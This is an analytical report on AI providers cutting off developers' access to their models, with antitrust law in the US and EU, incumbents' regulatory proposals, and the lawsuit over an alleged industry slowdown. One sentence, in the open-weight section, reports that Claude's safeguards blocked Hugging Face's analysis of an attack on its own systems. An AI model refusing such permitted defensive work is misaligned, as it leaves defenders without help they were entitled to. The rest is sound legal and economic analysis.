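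Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". He said OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Cursor also had a substitute, Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI unit in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had less leverage than it would have had in June. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the consultancy IDC, argued that the decision still strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

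The cutoff never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool, renamed Grok Build, now offers all the GPT-6 models, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement has stronger protections governing how customers may use its models and their outputs, but it hasn't described them. The companies kept the financial terms private, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

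OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses by the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI.

### What the customers did next

Windsurf removed direct access to the affected models for free and trial users. They could still use Claude by entering an API key, a code that lets software bill a customer's own account with the provider. Windsurf also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter and promoted it as an alternative.

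Chinese customers had more reason to turn to open-weight models. The absence of American models had already spurred the growth of Chinese ones, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Within days of Anthropic's ban, Z.ai (then usually called Zhipu) offered Claude users a plan for moving to its open-weight model, GLM-4.5. A year later, Z.ai was the strongest candidate for a maverick among the open-weight developers. The ban can't have been the main cause, but it did send customers to Z.ai who were used to paying for a frontier model.

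OpenClaw's users could pay the higher price or switch the software to another company's model. Some said the higher price was 10 to 50 times what users had paid before. DeepSeek's open-weight models were among the alternatives, but how many people moved to them is unknown.

Cursor's users never had to choose, but OpenAI had told them they could keep using its models for chat and supervised agent tasks with their own API keys. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that the keys would not have worked with background agents or automations, the features that run with the least supervision. The cutoff would have made OpenAI's models less autonomous inside Cursor, but Cursor could have run the same features on Grok, Claude or its own Chinese-based model.

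### Testing a safety reason for pretext

Four questions help show whether a provider that cites safety or security is really acting against a competitor. The table applies them to Anthropic's two 2025 decisions, with different results.

| Question | Windsurf | Chinese-owned firms |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cutoff follow risk or rivalry? | Rivalry: it began with reports of a sale to OpenAI and ended under another owner | Mainly risk: it covers firms that build no AI, though Anthropic also mentioned competition |
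| Does it reach the provider's own equally autonomous product? | No: Windsurf's users could still buy Claude Code | Yes: the barred firms lose Claude Code too |
| Did the provider give notice? | Less than a week | It announced no transition period |
| Would a narrower measure have worked? | Probably: a cap on volume, or a contract that kept outputs from OpenAI | Uncertain: checks on use can't stop a government from demanding data later |
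| Verdict | A commercial decision | A credible security measure with a commercial benefit |

Anthropic openly gave a commercial reason for cutting off Windsurf, so it didn't use safety as a pretext. A safety reason would have failed the test. The ban on Chinese-owned firms does better, largely because Anthropic gave up revenue from many customers that were no threat to its business. The ban is still blunt, since it treats a Chinese-owned retailer in Singapore like a military contractor.

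The amount of notice a provider gives can count for or against it. Short notice is reasonable in an emergency but harsh in a contract dispute. OpenAI gave Cursor nearly eleven weeks and left its existing models running, which was considerate to developers but suggests there was no urgent danger.

OpenAI's decision on Cursor falls between the two. OpenAI could cite specific past breaches, which Anthropic couldn't do with Windsurf. But it acted when a competitor bought the customer, and it kept selling Codex. The December agreement suggests that a narrower measure was available, although SpaceX might not have accepted stronger protections without the threat of a cutoff. The decision looks like a reasonable way to enforce a contract but a weak way to make agents safer.

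### American law on refusing to deal

American companies may generally choose their customers. A refusal by one company can break the Sherman Act's rule against monopolisation only if that company has monopoly power or is dangerously close to it. Windsurf found a substitute within days, and OpenAI served a twentieth of Cursor's traffic, so either customer would probably have lost on this requirement.

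The leading case supporting a customer that has been cut off is *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). One company owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains and for years had sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it had given up sales and its customers' goodwill to weaken a smaller competitor, without a good business reason.

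*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) made such claims much harder to win. A customer of AT&T complained that Verizon gave competing telephone companies poor access to its local network. The Supreme Court rejected the claim and placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had shared its network only because a statute required it to, so nothing suggested that it was giving up profitable business to hurt a rival.

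Windsurf's position was closer to Aspen Highlands' than to that of Verizon's competitors, since Anthropic had supplied it voluntarily and Windsurf was offering to pay. But Anthropic still sold to Windsurf's users through their own API keys. Computing power was also scarce. If Anthropic could sell the same capacity to someone else, it gave up no profit by refusing Windsurf, and a court would have little reason to infer a plan to exclude Windsurf.

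A general policy of not supplying competitors is safer still. In 2021 a federal judge held that Facebook could lawfully refuse competing apps access to its programming interface, though he left open whether withdrawing access from particular apps was illegal.

Courts examine whether a company's stated reason is the real one once a plaintiff has evidence of market power. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), Kodak said it withheld spare parts from independent repair firms to protect the quality of service. The Supreme Court found reason to doubt this, partly because Kodak let customers repair their own machines. A model provider would face similar doubt if it called a tool too dangerous to supply but let the tool's users connect to the same model with their own API keys.

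### European law

European Union law prohibits abuse by a dominant company, and dominance is somewhat easier to prove than monopoly power under American law. *Bronner* (1998) sets a strict test for refusals to give a rival access. The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher, had no objective justification, and concerned a service the publisher couldn't do without. Newspapers could also reach readers by post and through shops, so the network was not indispensable.

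*Android Auto* (2025) is more helpful to an agent company that has been cut off. Google had refused to make its dashboard software work with an Italian app for finding car chargers. The court held that the app's maker didn't have to prove that access was indispensable, because Google had built the platform for other companies' apps as well as its own. A model that a developer rents to thousands of other businesses looks much more like Android Auto than like a private delivery network. A dominant provider could therefore break the law by refusing access even if the customer could use other models.

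The same judgment lets a dominant company refuse access that would endanger the security or integrity of its platform. That would help a provider that could show how a particular agent had misused its model, but general worry about autonomous agents would probably not be enough. In *Hilti* (1991), a maker of nail guns claimed it had excluded other companies' nails because they were unsafe. The court replied that Britain had laws and authorities to deal with dangerous products, and that Hilti had not gone to those authorities. A model provider can answer that it is controlling its own product, whereas Hilti was judging someone else's, but it would still be wise to warn a regulator no later than the cutoff.

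Customers have little other protection if their supplier withdraws. Since September 2025, European rules have let cloud customers change provider on two months' notice. According to The Next Web's report on OpenAI's August notice, nobody has ruled on whether access to a model counts as a cloud service, and in any case the rules don't help a customer whose provider withdraws.

All of this applies to a provider acting alone. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to refuse the same start-up, they would face the stricter rules on agreements between competitors, and in the United States a safety reason would carry less weight. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress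 had already decided in favour of competition. Providers would need government permission before jointly cutting off a dangerous developer.

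## Judging incumbents' calls for regulation

Cutting off a careless developer works only if the developer depends on the provider's models. A law can also bind developers that don't depend on any provider, so a company that restrains itself has an honest reason to want one. Without a law, it may lose customers to less restrained rivals, and the accident it fears may happen anyway. Amodei wrote in September that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. But a law may also cost a company's rivals more than it costs the company, and the company might then want it even if it made nobody safer.

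### How a company can gain from a law that raises its costs

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed how a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs. Suppose a safety rule costs an incumbent $1 a month for each customer of its agent, but costs a small rival $6. If the rival raises its price by $6, the incumbent may be able to charge $3 more without losing customers, and so earn an extra $2 from each. The incumbent gains even if the rival stays in business, and it doesn't have to sell at a loss as it might in a price war.

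In the same year another economist, Bruce Yandle, described the alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists" behind American bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited because the legal shops were shut. An AI company can have both kinds of motive, sincerely fearing an accident and also welcoming a rule that delays a competitor. Its motives are therefore weak evidence of whether the law is good, since a law has the same effects whoever campaigned for it.

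American companies can usually lobby together for a law limiting AI autonomy without breaking antitrust rules, because the Supreme Court held in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) that joint lobbying is lawful even when the companies intend to eliminate competition.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in 2026

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airliners, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. He wanted outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block any model that failed. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

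Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require a developer to publish a report on its risks every six months and give an independent evaluator access to its best models. Fines would rise with global revenue. Congress could override state laws (preemption) only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework.

Amodei's essay of 30 November went further. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he proposed five principles:

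1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry them out, and regulators could stop training and internal use as well as release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to accept them.
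4. **A waiting period.** For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successor, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability if its safety measures had not kept up. Amodei left the levels to an expert agency.

In its main request, on 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also asked for evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment. OpenAI also endorsed four Californian bills and admitted that it had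 previously declined to support some of them. It has since backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

| Proposal | Whom it would cover |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500m a year from AI or spend over $1bn a year on AI research |
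| Amodei's five principles | Companies at or near the frontier |
| OpenAI's national rules | A few well-funded laboratories, chosen by what their models can do |
| FRONTIER Act, heaviest duties | Developers with revenue above $5bn that have also spent at least $10bn on AI in three years |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |

The figures for the FRONTIER Act come from *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, in the newsletter Amuse on X, which is partisan but explains the bill's tiers carefully. The last bill in the table, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit their models to the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

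### What this would mean for open-weight developers

A small open-weight developer would escape most of these rules. Even Z.ai, the strongest candidate for a maverick, had revenue of $105m in 2025, so Anthropic's framework would have covered it that year only if it had spent more than $1bn on AI research. An American law would in any case have limited power over a developer in Beijing.

A large open-weight developer would find some of the rules hard to follow. It could submit a model for testing before release. But Anthropic's framework would allow a regulator, in extreme cases, to restrict access to a model already in use, and nobody can restrict access to weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Under the framework, evaluators would also take active safeguards into account when judging a model's danger. Since users can easily remove an open model's safeguards, evaluators would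 have to discount them heavily. The same model might therefore pass if offered only as a hosted service but fail if its weights were released.

That difference in treatment reflects a real difference in risk, but it also favours the way Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models. Amodei's June essay doesn't discuss the difference because it never mentions open-weight models. If a frontier developer published its new model's weights during the waiting period, every other laboratory could use the model for research at once, while the developer had to wait up to 90 days. Unless the law forbade publication during the wait, the wait would do little.

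Restricting open models can also hurt defenders. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM to analyse the July attack on its systems because Claude's safeguards blocked the work.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry or its largest firms shape regulation to suit themselves. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it through fear-mongering. Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* reports that observers later believed Sacks and Elon Musk had helped to stop an order on AI testing, which Trump eventually signed.

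The most familiar version of the charge concerns cost. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up couldn't cope with complex rules. It compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs the approval process for generic copies of its own medicines. It also cites Amodei's statement to the Senate that open-source AI was on "a very dangerous path". The part about start-ups is weak as a criticism of the June proposals, because Anthropic had published its thresholds the month before and a ten-person firm would almost certainly fall below them.

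Karpf's version of the argument, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is harder to dismiss. He argues that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. If so, the law would cost Anthropic little and its less careful competitors a lot, as in the example of the $1 and $6 costs. Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine. But he doubts that evaluators could stay independent while working beside people who earn several times as much, and he expects many to apply for jobs at the companies they inspect. He notes that bank supervisors have power because the law gives it to them. Amodei's November principles partly meet this objection, since they would make embedded evaluators compulsory and let regulators block models, but they don't settle who pays the evaluators. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1bn over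 five years for its evaluation work.

A shortage of evaluators could also keep competitors out. Amuse on X imagines a bridge-building industry in which only three firms may inspect bridges and the wait for each appointment is nine months. A new builder could legally compete, but it may run out of money while it waits. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently saw this danger, because the bill would require Congress's auditors to check every year whether there were enough evaluators.

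The American Conservative adds that large firms may want to restrain one another. Frontier companies spend heavily because they fear a rival will overtake them, and a law that slowed them all would let them spend less. The magazine compares this with the 1930s, when Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations to keep prices up. His plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees. Large firms could therefore still be forming a cartel when small ones are exempt, which matters more because Amodei has also asked for an antitrust waiver.

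Incumbents can also capture a law by weakening it. In the autumn a draft bill by Anthropic leaked to the press. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the government could block a release only if the model risked causing $1bn in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. Only the Department of Commerce could seek the block, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the draft would override state laws without replacing them with a very strong federal standard.

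Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted and that Anthropic would revise the part on state laws. In November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A firm that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either provision, so this counts in Amodei's favour, provided Anthropic includes both in its next draft.

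### The reply about small firms, and the laws already passed

Anthropic responds to the charge about cost by proposing that rules apply only to established developers of the most capable models, so as not to burden start-ups. OpenAI makes a similar proposal, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). Anthropic has also moved towards exempting more small firms. Its earlier proposal for a transparency law set the revenue threshold at about $100m, as PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reported, and the June framework raised it to $500m.

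An invented example shows why the threshold matters. Suppose complying with a law costs $2m a year, regardless of company size. That is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a developer with $500m in revenue, and 20 per cent for a start-up with $10m. If the start-up normally makes a profit of 15 per cent of revenue, the law pushes it into a loss. If the law exempts the start-up, only the larger company pays, and the start-up gains a small advantage.

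The laws states have passed look more like the second case. In California, every developer above SB 53's computing threshold must publish information about each new frontier model and report serious incidents, but only those with revenue above $500m must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, also reserves its main duties for developers with revenue above $500m. Amodei describes Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic helped to pass, as transparency legislation of the same kind. Each Act has its own definitions, so a developer exempt in one state still has to check the others.

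California also passed two laws on auditors in September. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for recognising independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to hire them. AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 2029. The laws could increase the supply of evaluators before any law creates much demand for them, which would ease the shortage that critics fear.

On this evidence, the claim that safety laws are crushing AI start-ups is mostly wrong so far. A three-person company that rents a model and sells an agent has no obligations under SB 53. But this point about small firms doesn't address the concerns about open weights, evaluators or a cartel of large firms.

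The state laws also restrain risk-tolerant rivals less than incumbents might hope. SB 53 requires large developers to follow a safety framework, but each developer writes its own, so a company that wanted its agents to run without approval could write a framework that allowed it. Stricter proposals would close this gap but would cost more to comply with.

### Why sparing entrants also spares the riskiest ones

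The start-up in the earlier worked example, with only $200m to lose, would release an agent with an expected harm to society of $5bn. Anthropic's framework would not cover it if it has less than $500m in revenue and spends less than $1bn on research. A threshold that protects small entrants therefore exempts some of the developers that liability deters least. The framework also would not cover hobbyists, who have no revenue, or the maintainers of an agent framework such as OpenClaw, who don't train a model.

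Thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $139m, and at 10²⁵ about $14m. At the same chip speed, the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, the basis of R1, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek, the entrant that most alarmed the incumbents in 2025, would therefore have been below both thresholds.

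Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also criticise such thresholds. An AI system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, so a threshold based on training soon goes out of date. They would regulate large developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. This suits risks that arise inside a big laboratory, such as a model that escapes during training, but it makes the exemption for small firms permanent.

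Suppose the threshold were lowered to cover every start-up with revenue above $10m, at a compliance cost of $2m each. Suppose also that one of these start-ups would otherwise release the dangerous agent, and that the law would certainly prevent it. The law would then save $5bn in expected harm, which equals the compliance costs of 2,500 start-ups. If it covered 200 start-ups, compliance would cost $400m and the law would clearly be worthwhile. Covering 5,000 would cost $10bn, more than the law would save, even before counting the useful products that would never appear. Whether the law is worthwhile therefore depends on how rare dangerous releases are, which nobody knows well.

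A better approach is to make the duty to evaluate a model depend on how dangerous the model might be. A start-up could run an initial test for perhaps $20,000, or 0.2 per cent of $10m in revenue, and pay for a full evaluation only if the result was worrying. The government could also run and pay for the full evaluation, which would remove the objection about cost and still let it stop the release. OpenAI already wants rules based on capability, and Anthropic's framework suggests moving towards them. But if either company's proposal exempts small developers regardless of what their models can do, the dilemma remains.

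### Questions to put to a proposal

1. Which companies would it cover today, by name? The answer should include the sponsor's closest rivals and any entrant it has complained about.
2. What would the sponsor have to do that it doesn't do already? If the answer is very little, most of the cost falls on others.
3. What would the smallest covered company pay, as a share of its revenue, including the cost of waiting for an evaluator?
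4. Would it reach the developer most likely to cause the harm that its supporters describe, even if that developer is small or foreign?
5. Could an open-weight developer comply? If not, is the reason a danger that evaluators can demonstrate, or did the drafters simply assume that every model is a hosted service?
6. Who chooses and pays the evaluators, and can a developer appeal against a refusal?
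7. Which state laws and legal claims would it replace, and are the new rules at least as strong?
8. Who can change the thresholds, and how quickly? Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a new definition of a covered model would need the approval of Congress, which might take longer than developers need to build the next model.

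## Judging whether breaking the restraint does good or harm

It is a mistake to protect a restraint that does more harm than good, whether through a law that binds every developer, a purchase or an access cutoff. Competition authorities usually don't need to weigh the harm against the good, because they presume that rivals who agree to hold back are hurting their customers. A maverick that breaks a collusive restraint gives customers lower prices or better products, and only the colluding firms lose. Breaking a safety restraint may also help the maverick's customers, but it can harm outsiders by more than those customers gain. When it does, the maverick's ability to grow and make rivals follow it, which is valuable in an ordinary market, makes the harm larger.

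### A worked example

In this invented example, an entrant releases an agent of a kind that the incumbents have held back. The agent is worth $4bn more to its users than they pay for it. It also adds to the probability of an accident that would cost outsiders $500bn. The release does good on average if

**$4bn > added probability × $500bn**

The release's benefit equals the expected harm it adds when it raises the probability of the accident by 4/500, or 0.8 percentage points. If the chance of the accident would otherwise be 3 per cent, the release does more harm than good once it raises that chance above 3.8 per cent. The entrant may go ahead either way, since it would pay for only a small part of the harm.

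The verdict depends on two numbers that people dispute. The table shows the users' $4bn minus the expected harm to outsiders.

| Added probability | If the accident costs $50bn | If it costs $500bn | If it costs $5tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | +$3.95bn | +$3.5bn | −$1bn |
| 1 point | +$3.5bn | −$1bn | −$46bn |
| 5 points | +$1.5bn | −$21bn | −$246bn |

No one knows which cell of the table is right, because such accidents have happened too rarely to give a rate. An investigator can at least find out which number the two parties disagree about, and whether any obtainable evidence would put both their estimates on the same side of the break-even point.

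The most common estimate can also mislead, because the decision may depend on how much weight a single dissenter gets. Suppose nine experts put the added probability at 0.1 percentage points and a tenth puts it at 10. The nine would approve the release. But if all ten opinions deserve equal weight, the average is 1.09 points, the expected harm is $5.45bn, and the release is not worthwhile.

The $4bn benefit needs checking too. If $1.5bn of it comes from incumbents cutting the price of things they would have sold anyway, the incumbents lose exactly what their customers gain, so the net benefit is $2.5bn and the break-even point falls to 0.5 points. If the incumbents also respond by removing approval steps from their own agents, the calculation should include both the risk those agents add and the time they save their users.

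### Safety as a defence in American law

American courts don't weigh the overall good against the harm when competitors agree to hold back. In *Professional Engineers* (1978), a case about a ban on competitive bidding, the Supreme Court accepted that the engineers' work affected public safety, but held that exceptions for "potentially dangerous goods and services" would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

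Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, condemning them without examining their effects. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save a pacing agreement if a court decides that its sole purpose is to restrict output. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had refused new cases until the city paid them more. The Supreme Court held their boycott illegal *per se*, even though higher fees might have led to better defences.

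An agreement has a better chance in court if it is ancillary, meaning that a genuine joint project needs it. Suppose two laboratories build a shared test of whether agents can break into computers, and agree not to release the models under test until they have the results. A court could see the delay as part of the testing. If the laboratories instead agreed to stop all training for six months, the stop would be their only joint project.

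Even the rule of reason might not settle the worked example correctly. It weighs effects on competition, so a court would have trouble counting the harm that third parties avoid, as it would in a merger case.

This strictness has a good reason. Rivals gain from holding back whether or not the danger is real, so they are poor judges of it, and a court is badly placed to decide whether a release adds 0.5 or 1.5 points to a risk. Courts therefore leave exceptions to Congress. But if Congress does nothing, companies may be unable to make an agreement that would benefit the public.

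### European law, chickens and car exhausts

The European Union's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are somewhat more open to benefits for outsiders. Companies can defend an agreement that restricts competition if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves some competition. The Commission counts benefits to the wider public only to the extent that the product's buyers share in them. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also benefit from the cleaner air.

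Suppose a joint restraint on AI agents costs users $4bn and avoids $5bn of expected harm by lowering the chance of the $500bn accident by one percentage point. Society gains $1bn. If users would have suffered 60 per cent of the harm, they get back only $3bn of the $4bn they lose, and the agreement fails the European test. It passes only if they would have suffered at least 80 per cent. A restraint that is worthwhile overall can therefore fail the test, most likely when the harm falls on people who don't use the product.

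The Dutch competition authority applied similar reasoning to the "Chicken of Tomorrow", a plan by supermarkets, farmers and meat processors to stop selling chicken that fell below a common standard of animal welfare. Although the chickens had the most to gain, the authority's 2015 assessment counted their welfare only as far as shoppers would pay for it. The authority estimated that shoppers would pay 82 cents a kilo more for the improvements, while the plan would cost them €1.46, and concluded that the plan would break competition law.

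In 2020 the authority looked again and found that chicken sold in Dutch supermarkets exceeded the rejected standard. Campaigners had pressed the supermarkets to improve, and each supermarket could attract customers by doing more than the others. A common limit is therefore not always the quickest way to protect a third party, but it may be the only way if customers don't care about that party. For example, they might not care about the owner of a website that their AI agent damages.

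The EU car emissions case involved a worse kind of restraint. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen held technical meetings about systems that inject a liquid called AdBlue to clean diesel exhaust. From 2009 to 2014 they also agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far a car should go between refills, and assured one another that none would clean the exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875m, while Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. A maverick that fitted a bigger tank would have helped both its customers and people exposed to exhaust near roads. The case shows that engineers can meet for a legitimate technical purpose and still agree to make a product more harmful.

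### The request for an antitrust waiver

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei asked for some relief from these rules. He wrote that the government need not take part in talks between laboratories but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller (2026) explains that the waiver would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

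Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work that would give the public confidence. He and Amodei may not disagree much. Laboratories can probably compare safeguards and test each other's models under existing law, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but agreeing on a maximum pace would be far riskier legally. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and that existing legal routes offer different degrees of protection.

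The request got a poor reception in Washington. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption", which goes beyond Amodei's narrow waiver. FTC chairman Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that protect them from competition, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

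The accusation that safety agreements shield incumbents from competition fits some agreements better than others. If the leading laboratories only slowed down together, followers could catch up more easily, but if they set safety thresholds for every new model, they could influence when rivals' models were released. The unsigned newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* makes this second point about shared testing, and adds that the legal problem can exist even when the companies are sincere. A waiver limited to temporary delays would therefore give incumbents less power over entrants than one that covered common standards.

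Baker Botts notes that the signatories of the September White House accord agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards. But the accord doesn't replace an antitrust waiver, because encouragement from officials doesn't exempt companies from the Sherman Act. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval by officials would not have made the scheme legal.

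### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (as xAI was then called) in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove), and they hope to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

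The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as CBS News quotes them. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Professional Engineers* supports them on this point. They don't claim that the companies invented their safety fears. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

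The plaintiffs' evidence consists of public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' endorsements as acceptance. Two days after the endorsements, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan notes that the plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. That reading is harsh, because a company that asks whether something is legal may be trying to obey the law.

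To get past a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs need facts that make an agreement plausible. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone is not enough. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs because it shows direct contact between rivals. It does not show that the companies agreed on a pace, since they could have spent those weeks comparing security measures. Their later conduct doesn't look much like a joint slowdown either. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the suit, and Google released four Gemini models in about seven weeks. A secret agreement could still have covered training, where outsiders can see much less.

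The subscribers also have to show what they lost, which would mean comparing today's models with better ones that nobody built. Losses are much easier to show when they come from higher prices, as in a case about memory chips in the same court. The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026) reports that a judge refused in November to dismiss a claim that three chipmakers had jointly restricted supply. The buyers could point to simultaneous production cuts and a price rise of 171.8 per cent in a year.

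Damages could still be large. If a slowdown made 20 million subscriptions worth $1 less each month for a year, the loss would be $240m and treble damages would be $720m. The risk of such a claim gives even an innocent company a reason to avoid talking to its rivals about safety.

The case is at an early stage. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to split off its part of the case and take it to arbitration. By 16 November the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The judge's ruling did not address whether the companies broke the law. On the public evidence, the plaintiffs have a serious legal argument against the alleged agreement, but they have not yet shown that it exists.

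### How the law could allow a joint pause

Nearly a year before the lawsuit, Felstead argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of such claims could keep laboratories from useful safety work. He thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing and sharing of safety information, but he treats a joint pause as an exception. He examines four versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which several developers pause if one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

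| Version | Why the other developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They have signed a contract with one another | High; a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| Mutual auditor | Each has promised the same auditor to pause when told to | Uncertain; an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
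| Legal requirement | The law orders them to | None |

The pauses of 2026 appear to be voluntary, which is the safest kind legally but also the easiest for any company to abandon. Companies that want a firmer commitment run a greater legal risk unless the government orders the pause.

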